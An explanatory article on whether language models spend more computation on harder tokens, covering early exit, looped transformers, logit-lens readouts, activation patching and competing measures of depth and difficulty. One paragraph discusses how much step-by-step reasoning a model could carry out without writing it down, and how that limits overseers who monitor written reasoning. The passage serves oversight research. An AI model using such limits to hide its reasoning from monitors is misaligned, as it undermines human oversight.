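# Does the computation a model spends on a token reflect the token's difficulty?

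## Why a model might spend less computation on an easy token

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all current models are transformers, neural networks that pass each token through a stack of layers, and an ordinary transformer runs all its layers for every token. In the sentence "Of course, 17 times 24 is 408," the word "course" is easy to predict after "Of", while the final 8 completes a multiplication. An ordinary transformer that writes numbers digit by digit uses the same amount of computation for both. Kaplan (2026) makes a similar comparison in *One Size Does Not Fit All*, noting that a 28-layer model runs all 28 layers whether the token is a word in a stock phrase or the final digit of a calculation.

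Many researchers think it is wasteful to spend the same amount of computation on every token. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, argued that the time it takes to pose a problem is unrelated to the thought it takes to solve it (Fermat wrote his last theorem in a margin), and proposed a way for a network to vary its number of steps. Papers now often state the idea as fact. *Adaptive Computation Depth via Learned Token Routing in Transformers* (2026) assumes that a common word that is predictable from context needs much less computation than an unusual word in an unfamiliar phrase. This may be true, but the argument for it has several premises, and any one of them could be false even if the others are true.

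### How a transformer produces a token

For each token the network keeps a running vector of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer reads this vector and adds something to it. Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, write the process in a form equivalent to

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + fₗ(hₗ₋₁),

where hₗ is the state of the stream after layer l and fₗ is the layer's own contribution. That contribution comes from two parts: attention, which fetches information from the streams of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on the token's own stream. After the last layer, number n, an output matrix W turns the state into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one: p = softmax(W hₙ), leaving out a rescaling step. These are the next-token probabilities, from which the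 model picks what to write.

Training adjusts the weights to lower the cross-entropy loss. For each token in the training text, this loss is the token's surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The loss is about 0.1 nats (the unit of the natural logarithm) if that probability was 90 percent and about 2.3 nats if it was 10 percent. The loss has no term for the number of layers that did useful work.

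A layer can build only on the results of the layers below it, so the number of layers limits how many dependent steps a network can carry out before it produces a token, no matter how much each layer computes in parallel. In an ordinary transformer this limit is fixed. A looped model relaxes it by applying the same block of layers repeatedly. Le, Doan and colleagues (2026), in *Looped Transformers*, define such a model by the rule hᵣ₊₁ = F(hᵣ), where F has the same weights at every iteration r. Because the weights do not change, the number of iterations can be varied, and a model trained with up to eight can run with fewer. The appeal, as Wu, Heo and Tan (2026) explain in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, is that an easy token might get only two iterations and a hard one all eight.

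### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting less computation on easy tokens runs as follows.

1. Some predictions need more steps in sequence than others.
2. A network can finish a token early, either by stopping or by leaving its later layers with nothing to do.
3. Training favours networks that finish easy tokens early.
4. The network's internal state shows which tokens need more, and shows it early enough to be of use.

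The best evidence that some predictions need more steps than others comes from questions that chain facts together. To answer "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?", a model has to find the instructor before it can look up that person's teacher. Each link is called a hop. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch to answer questions of two, three and four hops without writing out intermediate steps. The number of layers the models needed grew linearly with the number of hops. In a trained four-hop model, the earlier intermediate people appeared in shallower layers. The researchers also derived a lower bound suggesting that transformers may be unable to avoid this layer-by-layer process.

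A network can sometimes skip steps that a person would take. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the factors, so a network that has learned this rule can write the 8 in 17 × 24 = 408 from 7 × 4 = 28, without working out the rest. Other problems allow steps to run in parallel. Checking whether 64 coins show an even number of heads takes 64 steps one coin at a time, but only six rounds if the coins are combined in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that transformers whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the input length can recognise regular languages, which covers keeping track of a changing state, and can decide whether a path connects two points in a graph. Under standard conjectures of complexity theory, no fixed depth is enough for either problem. So problems do differ in how much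 sequential computation they need, but the number of steps a person would count may not match the number of layers a network needs. And extra steps don't help with some hard tokens, such as the name of a stranger whom the text has not yet mentioned.

An ordinary transformer runs every layer on every token, so it can finish early only in the sense that its later layers add little of consequence. This is possible because each layer adds its output to the residual stream, and a layer that adds almost nothing leaves the state almost unchanged. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, found that later layers contribute much less to the stream than earlier ones, but on hard and easy problems alike. To save computation, engineers have to add an exit, which consists of a small component that reads a prediction from an intermediate layer and a rule that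 decides whether to accept it.

A model could not finish a token early if its upper layers did indispensable work on every token, such as converting the answer into a form that the output matrix can read. Kaplan measured something close to that. Halfway up a 24-layer model, he applied the output matrix directly to the stream and got an acceptable token, meaning one of the full model's most probable choices, about 1 percent of the time or less. With a fitted matrix in between, the figure rose to between 61 and 78 percent, so much of the information was already there, in coordinates that the output matrix could not use. Adding exits to a finished model can still make its predictions worse. *Variance Is Not Importance* (2026) tested exits at three intermediate layers of Mistral 7B, and the most cautious setting reduced computation by 6.4 percent while raising perplexity (the exponential of the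 average loss, so lower is better) from 11.32 to 15.63. The exits were trained only briefly, so this is weak evidence about what a model built for early exit could do. Stopping early can also affect later tokens, because attention at each layer reads what earlier tokens left at that same layer, and a token that stops halfway leaves nothing in the upper half. Something has to fill the gap, and the upper layers of an easy token may have been doing work that a later, harder token would have used.

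The weakest link for ordinary transformers is the claim that training favours finishing early. Suppose that training charged a price c for each layer, and write ℓ(d) for a token's loss after d layers. If each further layer helps less than the one before, another layer is worth running only as long as

ℓ(d) − ℓ(d + 1) > c.

When c is greater than 0, computation stops at different depths for different tokens, because the improvement from another layer falls below c sooner for some than for others. When c = 0, as in ordinary training, any improvement justifies another layer, so the best policy is to use every layer for both "course" and the 8. Because the inequality depends on the gain from one more layer, a sensible policy would use little computation on the stranger's name, which has a high loss but almost no gain.

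Some models have an incentive to use less computation because their designers added one to the training objective. Graves wrote that, without a limit, a network that can vary its number of steps will tend to "ponder" each input for as long as possible. He therefore added a time penalty to the loss, with a weight that the experimenter has to choose by hand and to which the results are quite sensitive. *Understanding Dynamic Compute Allocation in Recurrent Transformers* (Moosa, Lohit and colleagues, 2026) also adds a weighted term for depth to the cross-entropy loss. *N-vium* (2026) penalizes the expected depth per token, and setting the penalty's weight to zero leaves plain next-token training. *A transformer architecture alteration to incentivise externalised reasoning* (2026) explicitly rewards its model for exiting earlier.

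For ordinary transformers, the case that easy tokens get less computation is indirect. Curth and colleagues ask whether models might have learned to "reserve capacity" for harder tasks, even though their depth looks inefficient on average. Also, a token that the model already predicts with 99 percent confidence has a loss of about 0.01, so training on it barely changes the later layers. But those layers could still do either a lot or a little computation on that token.

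Even if extra steps help some tokens much more than others, the network, or the component that decides when to stop, needs a way to tell which ones. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) ranked tokens by their loss before any looping and then ran six iterations. Loss fell by 5.02 nats for the hardest tenth of tokens and by 0.49 for the easiest tenth, partly because a token that starts with a small loss has little room to improve. A learned gate controls how much each iteration writes to a token's state, but it hardly responded to difficulty. Its correlation with difficulty lay between −0.07 and −0.04, where a value near −1 would have meant a strong tendency to open for harder tokens. Ranking tokens by loss requires the true next token, which a model doesn't have when it is generating text.

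No algorithm can find the minimum number of steps in general because, as Graves pointed out, doing so would amount to solving the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever finishes. Practical models therefore rely on learned guesses about when to stop. Moosa and colleagues compare a guess made once, from the shallow state before looping begins, with a guess updated after each iteration. The early guess takes little computation but is based on less information than the later one, which comes after the model has already done some of the computation that stopping early was meant to save.

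Confidence, the most common signal for stopping early, can be high even when the prediction is wrong, as it was with the early exits on Mistral 7B. Kaplan gave a 7-billion-parameter model sixty arithmetic word problems, all of which it solved when run in full. When the model stopped halfway through its layers on every token it predicted there with at least 70 percent confidence, it solved twelve. Yet 87 percent of the early tokens were ones the full model might have written, a better result than the same setting achieved on any of the other six kinds of text. Kaplan's explanation is that an answer has about two hundred tokens, of which perhaps five determine the result, so errors on those five barely change the average.

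### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that computation follows difficulty may mean any of three things, and the evidence needed rises steeply from one to the next.

The weakest evidence is a correlation: tokens that are harder by some measure also get more computation by some measure. Even the measures of computation can disagree, since layers executed, layers that mattered and iterations run can all give different answers. Such a correlation is easy to find but hard to interpret. Moosa and colleagues object that nobody can directly observe the difficulty of a token in natural text, and that it is mixed up with the architecture and the training method, so a match may be incidental. Kaplan asked a model to explain the same sixty topics in English and in Chinese, and the Chinese text tolerated far fewer early exits. Because the topics were identical, the difference came from the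 language, or possibly from the translation, which no native speaker had reviewed. Using depth to measure the difficulty of a topic would have led to the mistaken conclusion that the same topics were harder in Chinese.

A stronger claim is that a network uses more depth on a harder problem even when the wording, length and type of answer stay the same. Curth and colleagues call this adaptive depth use, meaning that the depth a model relies on to produce an output scales with the difficulty of the task. They test it with short family stories in which the model must work out how two people are related, and the answer is always a single token. The test doesn't fully control for length, because stories with more hops between the two people are also longer.

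The strongest claim is that spending more computation on harder tokens improves predictions, compared with spending the same total evenly. This doesn't follow from the other claims, because a model may run longer on harder inputs without doing better on them. Moosa and colleagues found that their models spent more iterations on problems larger than any in training and still failed to solve them. Testing the strongest claim requires separating allocation, meaning which tokens get more computation, from depth-robustness, meaning how little a model loses when every token gets less. Wu and colleagues found that, at their smallest model size, a model trained to run three iterations for every token was only about 0.02 bits per byte of text worse than one trained to run eight, while the gap between their smallest and largest models was 0.24. In that setting, a rule that stopped tokens after about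 three iterations on average could beat the uniform three-iteration model by at most about 0.02, however well it chose which tokens to stop early.

### Why the answer matters

Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of neural networks, would like to treat depth as a sign of effort. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) look for the layer at which a token's prediction comes close to its final form, and treat tokens that settle late as the product of more thinking. In one version of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the share of late-settling tokens in an answer had an average correlation of 0.83 with accuracy, compared with −0.54 for answer length. The share may therefore help pick out good answers. But the model runs all 36 of its layers for every token, and a correlation with the accuracy of whole answers does not test whether harder tokens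 settle later. Describing late settling as "effort" depends on the four premises above.

Depth also matters to people who monitor models by reading the reasoning they write out. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring the longest chain of computation a model can carry out between one piece of readable text and the next, as a proxy for how much step-by-step reasoning could stay unwritten. Across open-weight models, this number mostly follows the layer count. Looping could raise it, and may already be in use outside the laboratory. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) covered reports that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", a term that Le and colleagues treat as interchangeable with looping. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor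 of two of GPT-4's. All these figures are upper limits. If models used more depth on harder tokens, an overseer might be able to find where a model comes near its limit. Otherwise, the depth at which a token settles is a poor guide to hidden reasoning, and the limit is the safer number to watch.

A reliable way to stop early on easy tokens would also save a good deal of money, because most of the cost of running large deployed models is the pass through all layers for every token. Kaplan estimated speedups of 1.13 to 1.38 times on his 7-billion-parameter model, depending on the kind of text. The largest was on arithmetic, where early exit badly damaged the answers. Batching makes it harder for looped models to save computation, because servers process many sequences together and a batch keeps running until its slowest token stops. In one of Wu and colleagues' models, the average token stopped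 after 2.8 iterations, but a batch of 32 sequences ran for 4.4.

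## What counts as the amount of computation spent on a token

Papers on this subject measure a token's computation in at least four ways, often without distinguishing them:

- Layers run is the number of layers, or of iterations in a looped model, that the network executes for the token.
- Sufficient depth is the smallest number of layers after which a forced exit already gives the full model's answer.
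- Settling depth is the first layer at which the intermediate prediction comes close to the final one.
- Causal depth is how far into the network the layers still affect the output.

Only the number of layers run measures computation in the sense relevant to electricity and hardware use. The other quantities describe what the computation achieved, and measuring them requires reading or altering the network's internal states.

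### Layers run

An ordinary transformer uses the same number of layers for every token. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* (2026) describes such a model's depth as "fixed in the weights". The arithmetic per token grows along a text because attention reads from more earlier tokens, but that growth depends on the token's position, not its difficulty.

An ordinary transformer runs every layer on every token, so a claim that it does "less computation" on easy tokens has to mean that exiting early would not have made the prediction worse, that the prediction settled at an early layer, or that the upper layers had little effect on the output. Any of these could be true of a token while the others are false.

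In a model with exits, layers run does vary. *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (2022) gives a typical rule. After layer i the model computes a confidence score cᵢ between 0 and 1 for the current token, and it stops if

cᵢ ≥ λᵢ,

where λᵢ is a threshold for that layer. Otherwise it runs layer i + 1 and checks again, up to the last layer. An exit rule in a looped model does the same with iterations. If an engineer lowers the thresholds, tokens stop earlier although the text is no easier, so layers run depends on the rule as well as on the token. Because of batching, it can also understate the cost.

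To learn what a given depth can do, an experimenter can fix the depth instead of letting a rule choose it. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) does this with a model converted to run in loops. In one test, the model made a prediction after each of 14 iterations for each of 100 tokens. Such data show whether the looped block is useful at a given iteration. They don't show whether a selector could pick the right iteration, a question the paper leaves to future work.

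### Reading a prediction from a middle layer

To find a token's sufficient depth or settling depth, a researcher needs to know what the model would predict if it stopped at a middle layer. The usual tool is the logit lens (logits are the scores that go into softmax).

1. Run the text through the whole model and save the state of the residual stream after every layer.
2. Take the state hₗ after layer l, at the position from which the model predicts the next token.
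3. Treat hₗ as if it were the final state: rescale it with the model's final normalisation step N, multiply by the output matrix W and apply softmax.

The readout is therefore

p̃ₗ = softmax(W N(hₗ)).

The final state is the middle state plus everything that the remaining layers add:

hₙ = hₗ + fₗ₊₁(hₗ) + … + fₙ(hₙ₋₁).

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) explains that the logit lens sets the contributions of all remaining layers to zero. The logit lens works poorly on some models, but on GPT-2, where researchers first used it, its readouts moved fairly steadily towards the final answer. *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) applies the same kind of readout after each iteration of a looped model.

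Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) point out in *LayerSkip* that reading out a layer is equivalent to exiting there. They examined a Python function written by the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 1, which has 32 layers, and found the earliest layer at which each token was the top prediction. Tokens needed 23.45 layers on average, so even a perfect exit rule that required no computation itself could have saved only about 26 percent of the computation. The word "for" at the start of a loop, which a programmer would call easy, needed all 32 layers. The word "range" was the top prediction as early as layer 7, stopped being the top prediction between layers 22 and 26, and then returned. Its sufficient depth is 7 if the first appearance counts, and more than 26 if it has to remain the top prediction.

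The saving is much smaller when early exits must preserve the accuracy of whole answers. In *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, Wei, Du and colleagues (2026) gave their exit rule an unrealistic advantage by letting it compare each layer's scores with the final layer's and stop at the first layer whose scores were similar enough. They then chose the similarity threshold that skipped the most layers while lowering accuracy by no more than about five percentage points. Across six models and two tests, one of general knowledge and one of school mathematics, the share of layers skipped ranged from zero to 7.3 percent. On the general knowledge test it was 4.7 percent for Llama 2 7B and 0.2 percent for the newer Llama 3 8B. These figures are compatible with the 26 percent because Elhoushi and colleagues checked each token against a text that the full model had already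 written, whereas in Wei and colleagues' test one wrong token could spoil the rest of an answer. Wei and colleagues' rule was also stricter, since it required similar scores across the vocabulary and not just the same top token.

Settling depth uses the same readouts with a different criterion. Chen and colleagues measure the distance between the readout and the final prediction p with the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

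JSD(p, p̃ₗ) = H(½p + ½p̃ₗ) − ½H(p) − ½H(p̃ₗ),

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The divergence is zero when the two predictions are identical and, with logarithms to base 2, never exceeds 1. A token's settling depth is the first layer at which the divergence is 0.5 or less, even if the prediction moves away again afterwards. A researcher can compute it only after the full model has run, because the formula contains the final prediction.

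### Skipping layers and replacing states

A readout does not show whether a layer affected the output. According to *PatchLens* (2026), the logit lens shows "what information is present in an activation at a given layer", but the model may never use that information. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example from small models trained on sequences of nested brackets. The researchers could read the nesting depth from the internal states early on, but removing the part of the state that carried it hardly changed performance. Blocking one attention link, to the most recent bracket still open, ruined performance. These models had only two layers, and the paper does not test whether larger models behave the same way.

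Causal depth therefore requires an intervention, and the simplest is to skip a layer. Csordás and colleagues ran a prompt normally and saved the states. They then ran it again with layer s removed, so that the state passed through unchanged:

h̄ₛ = h̄ₛ₋₁.

The bar marks the altered run. All later layers still ran, but on the altered state. The researchers compared the two runs' output probabilities, and also measured how much each later layer l changed what it added to the stream:

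‖fₗ(hₗ₋₁) − fₗ(h̄ₗ₋₁)‖ / ‖fₗ(hₗ₋₁)‖.

They recorded the largest change over all positions and prompts, in case some layers mattered only occasionally. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half of the network had little effect on what later layers added, but it changed the output as much as skipping an earlier layer did. So even within one experiment, causal depth may end near the middle of the network or near the top, depending on whether the researcher counts effects on later layers or on the output.

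Activation patching replaces a state with one from another run to show where a model uses a particular piece of information. For example, a model might continue the prompt "Anna is Ben's mother. Ben is Carl's father. So Anna is Carl's" with "grandmother". If "sister" replaces "mother", the right continuation becomes "aunt". Curth and colleagues ran the following procedure on stories like this.

1. Run the original prompt and save every state.
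2. Run the changed prompt and check that the model's answer changes.
3. Run the changed prompt again, but at one layer and one position overwrite the state with the saved one from the original run. Let the remaining layers run from there.
4. Measure how far the answer moves back towards the original.

For the last step, let D be the score of "grandmother" minus the score of "aunt" at the output. The recovery is

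R = (D_patched − D_changed) / (D_original − D_changed),

with negative values set to zero. If D is 3.1 in the original run, −2.9 in the changed run and 0.1 after patching, then R = 3.0 / 6.0 = 0.5, and the patch has restored half of the difference.

High recovery from patching the changed word at layer 6 means that the word's information is still there, either because it has not yet moved to later tokens or because it will be copied directly to the last position. High recovery from patching the last position at layer 6 means that the information has already arrived there and that no later layer brings in enough conflicting information to undo the patch. The layers in between, where neither patch works well, move and combine the information. The method takes a lot of computation because each combination of layer and position needs its own run.

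### One token through ten layers

Suppose a ten-layer model with a three-token vocabulary reads the sentence about Anna. The table shows invented readouts at the last position. The distance column is the Jensen–Shannon divergence from the final prediction, in base 2. The last column is the final probability of "grandmother" when the model skips that layer and runs all the others.

| Layer | "grandmother" | "mother" | "aunt" | Distance from final | "grandmother" at the output without this layer |
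|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.05 | <0.01 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.63 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.90 |

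The number of layers run is 10. The sufficient depth is 4, the first layer where "grandmother" has the highest probability, although it loses the lead at layer 5 and regains it at layer 6. The settling depth is 7 with a threshold of 0.1. It would be 3 with Chen and colleagues' threshold of 0.5, although "mother" is still the top prediction at that layer. The causal depth is 8 if we count a layer as mattering when removing it changes the final probability by more than 0.1.

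Layer 8 matters even though the prediction was almost final at layer 7, because in this invented model layer 9 lowers the score of the leading token and layer 8 raises it beforehand. An exit after layer 7 leaves out both adjustments, which roughly cancel. Skipping only layer 8 leaves the reduction in place, and the probability falls to 0.63. Something similar may happen in real models. Curth and colleagues found that in almost all their models the final layers lowered the probability of the family words that had been prominent a few layers earlier.

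A researcher could also summarise the last column with an average. Csordás and colleagues use a "depth score",

d = Σ l·eₗ / Σ eₗ,

in which eₗ is the size of the effect of skipping layer l. They compute it from effects on later tokens, but the same formula applied to the changes in the table gives 3.7. One paper could therefore report that 40 percent of the network was enough for this token and another that 80 percent of it mattered, without disagreeing about any fact.

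Such misunderstandings are likely because papers use the same term for different quantities. Curth and colleagues use "effective depth" for the depth that a model relies on to produce an output. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, use it for a number that summarises how fast the similarity between layers' states falls as the layers get further apart. This number is not one of the four quantities above, and Gahtan and colleagues warn that their low values largely reflect correlated updates and are not evidence of unused layers.

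### Computation that serves later tokens

All these measures rely on the assumption that the computation at a position serves the prediction at that position. But it may serve later predictions instead, because attention lets later tokens read the states of earlier ones. For example, a model that has read "Anna is Ben's mother" could work out that Anna is Carl's grandmother when it reads "Ben is Carl's father", and store the result there. The last position would then only have to retrieve the answer, so its prediction might settle early even though the problem took several steps.

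Training can produce such behaviour because it minimises the sum of the losses at all positions, ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓ_T, and the state at position i affects the loss at every later position that attends to it. Training therefore also adjusts the weights to make the state useful for later predictions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two ways this could happen. In pre-caching, the model computes something at one position that is irrelevant to the next token but useful later. In the "breadcrumbs" case, the features that help predict the next token also happen to help with later tokens. To separate the two, they used "myopic" training, which blocks gradients from later losses to earlier positions. A myopic model can still use information from earlier positions, but its training doesn't reward computing anything there specifically for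 later tokens.

The researchers first built a task in which pre-caching helps. Each position receives a random number x and a switch. The correct output is x when the switch is off, and the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers when it is on. No position needs the sine of its own number, but a two-layer network does far better if every position computes that sine in the first layer and the second layer adds up the ten results. The ordinary model did this, and the researchers could read the sine from its state after the first layer. With the switch on at 30 percent of positions, its normalised error was 0.003, against 1.03 for the myopic model and 1.26 for a model that always answers zero. With the switch on at only 1 percent of positions, about nine in ten of the sines never contributed to any answer, yet the ordinary model still computed them, and its error was 0.096 against 1.10.

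In natural text the effect was smaller. On a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, myopic training raised the loss from 3.28 to 3.40, while a model with no access to earlier tokens had a loss of 5.33. Most of the benefit later tokens got from earlier ones therefore came from breadcrumbs. The myopic model was slightly better at the start of a text, where there are few earlier tokens to use, and worse later on. Pre-caching became more important in larger models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

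*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) found a wider gap in tiny models trained on simple children's stories, with a loss of 3.29 for myopic training and 2.53 for ordinary training. The models and texts differ too much for a direct comparison with the GPT-2 result, but both gaps imply that some computation at a token serves later ones. The models' record of how far into the story a token was depended on pre-caching, while simple grammar hardly did.

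Rofin and colleagues identify another way features can arise, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a feature that is useful at some positions may appear at others where it helps predict neither the next token nor a later one. A token's upper layers may therefore add a lot to the residual stream without improving any prediction, so a large contribution is not evidence that the token is difficult.

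Computation for later tokens matters most where the current token is trivial. Some experiments insert filler tokens, such as rows of dots, before an answer to give a model more room to compute. The next dot is easy to predict, but the layers that run on it may be helping to compute the answer. Wu, Morris and Levine found evidence on multiplication problems that such tokens help because of this pre-caching. Models can also do this on ordinary words. For example, Curth and colleagues' fine-tuned models combined family relations before they reached the question.

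Researchers can partly separate the computation used for the current prediction from the computation used for later tokens by changing where they intervene and where they measure. Csordás and colleagues skipped layers only at positions up to a chosen point in the text and measured the effect on later positions. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect on later tokens, apart from a few layers at the top, although nearly all layers mattered for the current prediction. A token's causal depth in that model is therefore much smaller for the text that follows than for the prediction made at that token. An experiment that skips a layer at every position at once combines the two effects, so its result for a hard token may partly reflect computation at the easy tokens before it.

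## What makes a token difficult

Testing whether computation follows difficulty requires a measure of difficulty that does not itself depend on depth. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur, 2021) equates the computational difficulty of an input with its prediction depth, roughly the layer at which the network's answer becomes fixed. The paper reports simple relationships between this depth and the network's uncertainty, its accuracy and how quickly it learned the example. Prediction depth is useful for sorting examples, but it can't be evidence that hard inputs need more layers, because it defines hard inputs as those that need more layers.

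Researchers also use "difficulty" for at least five other things:

- Required steps are the operations that have to run one after another to reach the answer, such as hops in a chain of facts, arithmetic operations or the steps of a parser.
- Unpredictability is how much the context leaves open about the next token, even for an ideal predictor.
- The model's error is how far its probabilities fall short of the ideal predictor's.
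- The gain from computation is the loss at depth d minus the loss at full depth, ℓ(d) − ℓ(n).
- Difficulty for people shows up in school grades, contest levels, error rates and reading times.

A short calculation relates unpredictability, error and gain. Let q be the true probabilities of the next token in a given context, meaning how often each token would follow if the context occurred many times. Let p_d be the model's prediction after d layers. The average loss at depth d is

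E[ℓ(d)] = H(q) + KL(q‖p_d).

The entropy H(q) measures unpredictability. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p_d) is the extra loss from predicting p_d when the truth is q, and it is zero only if the two are the same. Subtracting the average loss at full depth n gives the average gain:

E[ℓ(d) − ℓ(n)] = KL(q‖p_d) − KL(q‖p_n).

The entropy cancels, so a token's unpredictability alone adds nothing to the gain. A large error at full depth doesn't imply a gain either, since the error may be equally large at every depth.

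In natural text most contexts occur only once, so nobody can measure q. Researchers see only the surprisal of the token that occurred, which mixes entropy, error and luck. This is one way to read Moosa and colleagues' objection that a token's difficulty in natural text cannot be observed.

### Five tokens on which the measures disagree

The table shows how a capable model would typically fare on five kinds of token.

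| Token | Required steps | Unpredictability | Model's error | Gain from more computation | Difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next digit of a random code | None | As high as a digit allows | None | None once the model expects a random digit | Impossible to guess, easy to read |
| The 8 in 17 × 24 = 408 | One small multiplication | None | Low | Large until the multiplication is done | Primary school |
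| Two-hop fact memorised whole | Two on paper, one by recall | None | Low | None after the recall | Hard without looking it up |
| Later pieces of a rare name from earlier in the text | One lookup | Almost none | Low | None after the lookup | Easy |
| "the" in a contest proof | Few | Usually low | Low | Usually small | Hard proof, easy word |

An ideal predictor gives each digit of a random code a probability of 10 percent, so its loss on each digit is ln 10, about 2.30 nats. A network needs some computation to recognise that a digit comes next and that the digits follow no pattern. After that, more layers cannot lower the average loss.

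At an early layer, a model can be about as uncertain about the 8 in 17 × 24 = 408 as about a random digit in a code. Suppose its early prediction for the 8 reflects only how often products end in each digit. Of the hundred possible pairs of last digits, 12 give a product ending in 8, so the prediction gives 8 a probability of 0.12 and the loss is 2.12 nats. The loss on the random digit also starts above 2 nats. Multiplying 7 by 4 brings the loss on the 8 close to zero, but further computation doesn't reduce the loss on the random digit. An exit rule that continues whenever the model is uncertain would stop on the 8 soon after the multiplication, but it would run every layer on the random digit.

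Numerals in ordinary text may behave in both ways. *Per-Token Fixed-Point Convergence in Depth-Recurrent Transformers* reports the depth at which different types of token stopped in looped models that had no trained halting component. On simple children's stories, numerals stopped at the greatest depth. On educational web pages, they stopped at a mean depth of 3.81, earlier than punctuation (4.16) and words (4.25). The paper attributes this to the simple recurring arithmetic in the stories, whereas numerals on web pages are often rare, isolated tokens that the model "cannot resolve further". This explanation is consistent with the random code, but the two experiments also differed in scale, so the type of text may not be the only cause.

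Counting the steps needed to predict a token can be a misleading measure of its difficulty. Completing "The mother of the author of *Frankenstein* was" takes two steps for someone who first identifies the author as Mary Shelley. But a model can recall "Mary Wollstonecraft" in one step if the whole statement appeared often enough in its training data.

Single-hop facts also vary in difficulty, and which ones are difficult depends on the model. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, asked models for the capitals of places whose largest city is not the capital, such as Illinois, where the capital is Springfield rather than Chicago. They used the logit lens to compare the two answers at every layer. GPT-2 favoured the wrong city throughout, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 favoured the right one throughout. The 13-billion-parameter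 OLMo 2 favoured the wrong city in its middle layers and the right one later. The later layers corrected the answer only in OLMo 2, so whether depth helps depends on the model as well as the question.

A rare name is difficult if we judge by how often its tokens occur in general, but it is not difficult to predict when the text has already mentioned it, because a model can copy the rest of the name once it has written the first piece. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* grouped tokens by their position in the vocabulary list, as a stand-in for frequency, and measured how much the loss fell for each group over six iterations. It fell by 3.39 nats for rare tokens and 1.92 for punctuation and single bytes, but the drop was a smaller share of the initial loss for rare tokens (42 percent) than for punctuation and bytes (67 percent). The rare group also includes both names that appear for the first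 time and names that the model only has to copy.

A model uses some layers to read a rare name even when the name is easy to predict. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) studied how a model reassembles a word that arrives in several tokens. By the paper's measure, the model had largely reassembled two-token words by layer 2 and six-token words by layer 6, 19 percent of the way through the network. This work happens after the name has appeared, so it doesn't show how hard the name was to predict.

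The word "the" is usually easy, even in a proof, but sometimes choosing "the solution" over "a solution" commits the writer to claiming that the solution is unique. *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) compared words of moderate surprisal in newspaper articles and found that "the" was among the most common words GPT-2 XL resolved late, and also among the most common it resolved early. Difficulty therefore has to be measured in context rather than inferred from a list of easy words.

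### The measure an allocator needs

Giving easy tokens less computation makes sense if "easy" means that more computation wouldn't help. A system that allocated computation in proportion to surprisal would spend the most on random codes, where the extra computation may not help at all. A system that allocated it by the model's error would also spend a lot on a birth year that the model had learned wrongly, and would get the same wrong year at every depth. The number of steps a token requires is a better measure, but it overstates the computation needed when the model has memorised a result or found a shortcut. A system should allocate computation by how much it would improve the prediction.

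More iterations can also make predictions worse. The looped model in *Gated Recurrent Transformers* was trained with six iterations, and its loss rose from 2.68 nats at six to 2.69 at 8, 2.72 at 10 and 2.74 at 12. *Looped Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tracks single tokens in looped models that fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right. In four of its examples, further iterations moved the prediction towards the correct token, by copying from nearby text, choosing between meanings, settling the grammar or using the wider context. In a fifth, they changed an early correct prediction to a wrong one.

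Measuring the gain requires choosing a starting depth d. If d is very small, nearly every token has a large gain, because the model has barely begun to process its context. In *Gated Recurrent Transformers*, 77 percent of the fall in loss came in the first two of the six iterations, so the total gain mostly reflects computation that any sensible allocator would run anyway. The paper also reports an almost perfectly linear relationship between a token's initial loss and its total improvement (R² = 0.998), and presents this as computation going to harder tokens. But the improvement is the initial loss minus the final loss, so it would rise linearly with the initial loss even if the final loss were unrelated to it.

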